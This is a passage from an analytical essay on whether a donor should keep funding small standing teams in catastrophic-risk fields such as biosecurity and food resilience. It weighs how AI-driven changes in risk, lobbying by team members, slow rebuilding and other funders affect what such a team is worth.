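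AI could also make recall more likely by increasing other risks. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Forethought thinks war between great powers may be especially likely just before superintelligence arrives, as countries compete for control of it. If AI halves what a core saves but doubles the annual chance of recall from 3.6% to about 7%, the two effects cancel, and the donor can again justify spending up to $5 million a year.

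A higher risk raises the chance of recall only if the donor responds to it. If AI has already made a pandemic several times as likely, the donor should consider funding more biosecurity work now. Keeping a small core and waiting for better evidence makes sense when the danger is uncertain or distant.

### Lobbying, late recall and other funders

The donor will depend on a core's members for evidence about whether the core is still needed, because they know the field best, but they also have an interest in keeping it open. The National Guard commanders who gave optimistic estimates of their units' readiness had a similar conflict of interest. Keeping a $3 million-a-year core open for three unnecessary years would cost $9 million, about as much as its entire expected net value in the earlier example with a 3% annual chance of recall.

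A fixed term makes this less likely. The donor could fund the core for five years and close it at the end unless an outside reviewer recommends an extension. At the start, the donor should also write down the conditions for recall, as untanglerfish suggested to 80,000 Hours. The reviewer should have no stake in the donor's AI programme either, because that programme's staff would gain from closing the core. Some bias would remain, because even an independent reviewer has to get much of the evidence from people in the field.

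Recall may also come too late. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that if governments wait to govern AI until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". A catastrophic-risk field has the same problem. If a core of 10 people can grow by at most 25% a year, the hiring limit in RAND's simple example, it would need about six years to reach 40. A donor who waits until 2032 to conclude that advanced AI is coming later than expected would not have a full team until about 2038, and the disaster might come first.

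This is an argument for recalling people in stages. For example, the donor could agree to add five people if no AI system has met the panel's definition of AGI by the end of 2029, or sooner if governments agree to pause AI development. At ALLFED's cost per researcher, five people would cost $400,000 a year. If later evidence weakened the case for expanding, the donor could stop without having paid for a complete rebuild. Some crises would still develop too quickly for any expansion to help, and the core's value would then depend on what its existing members could do in the first weeks.

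Finally, another funder might pay for the core if the donor does not. If there is a 70% chance of that, the donor's $3 million a year adds only 30% of the $140 million saving, or $42 million. At a 3.6% annual chance of recall, that justifies spending at most $1.5 million a year. The $3 million is worth spending only if the chance of another funder paying is below about 40%.

This chance differs between fields. Governments employ many pandemic specialists and arms-control officials, so a private donor should pay mainly for work they cannot or will not do, such as unofficial talks between rival countries. Food resilience depends much more on ALLFED and its few donors. Donors who read the same AI forecasts may also leave at the same time, each assuming that somebody else will stay. A donor considering leaving should therefore ask the others early whether they will stay, and get a firm commitment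 to fund particular people for particular years before withdrawing.
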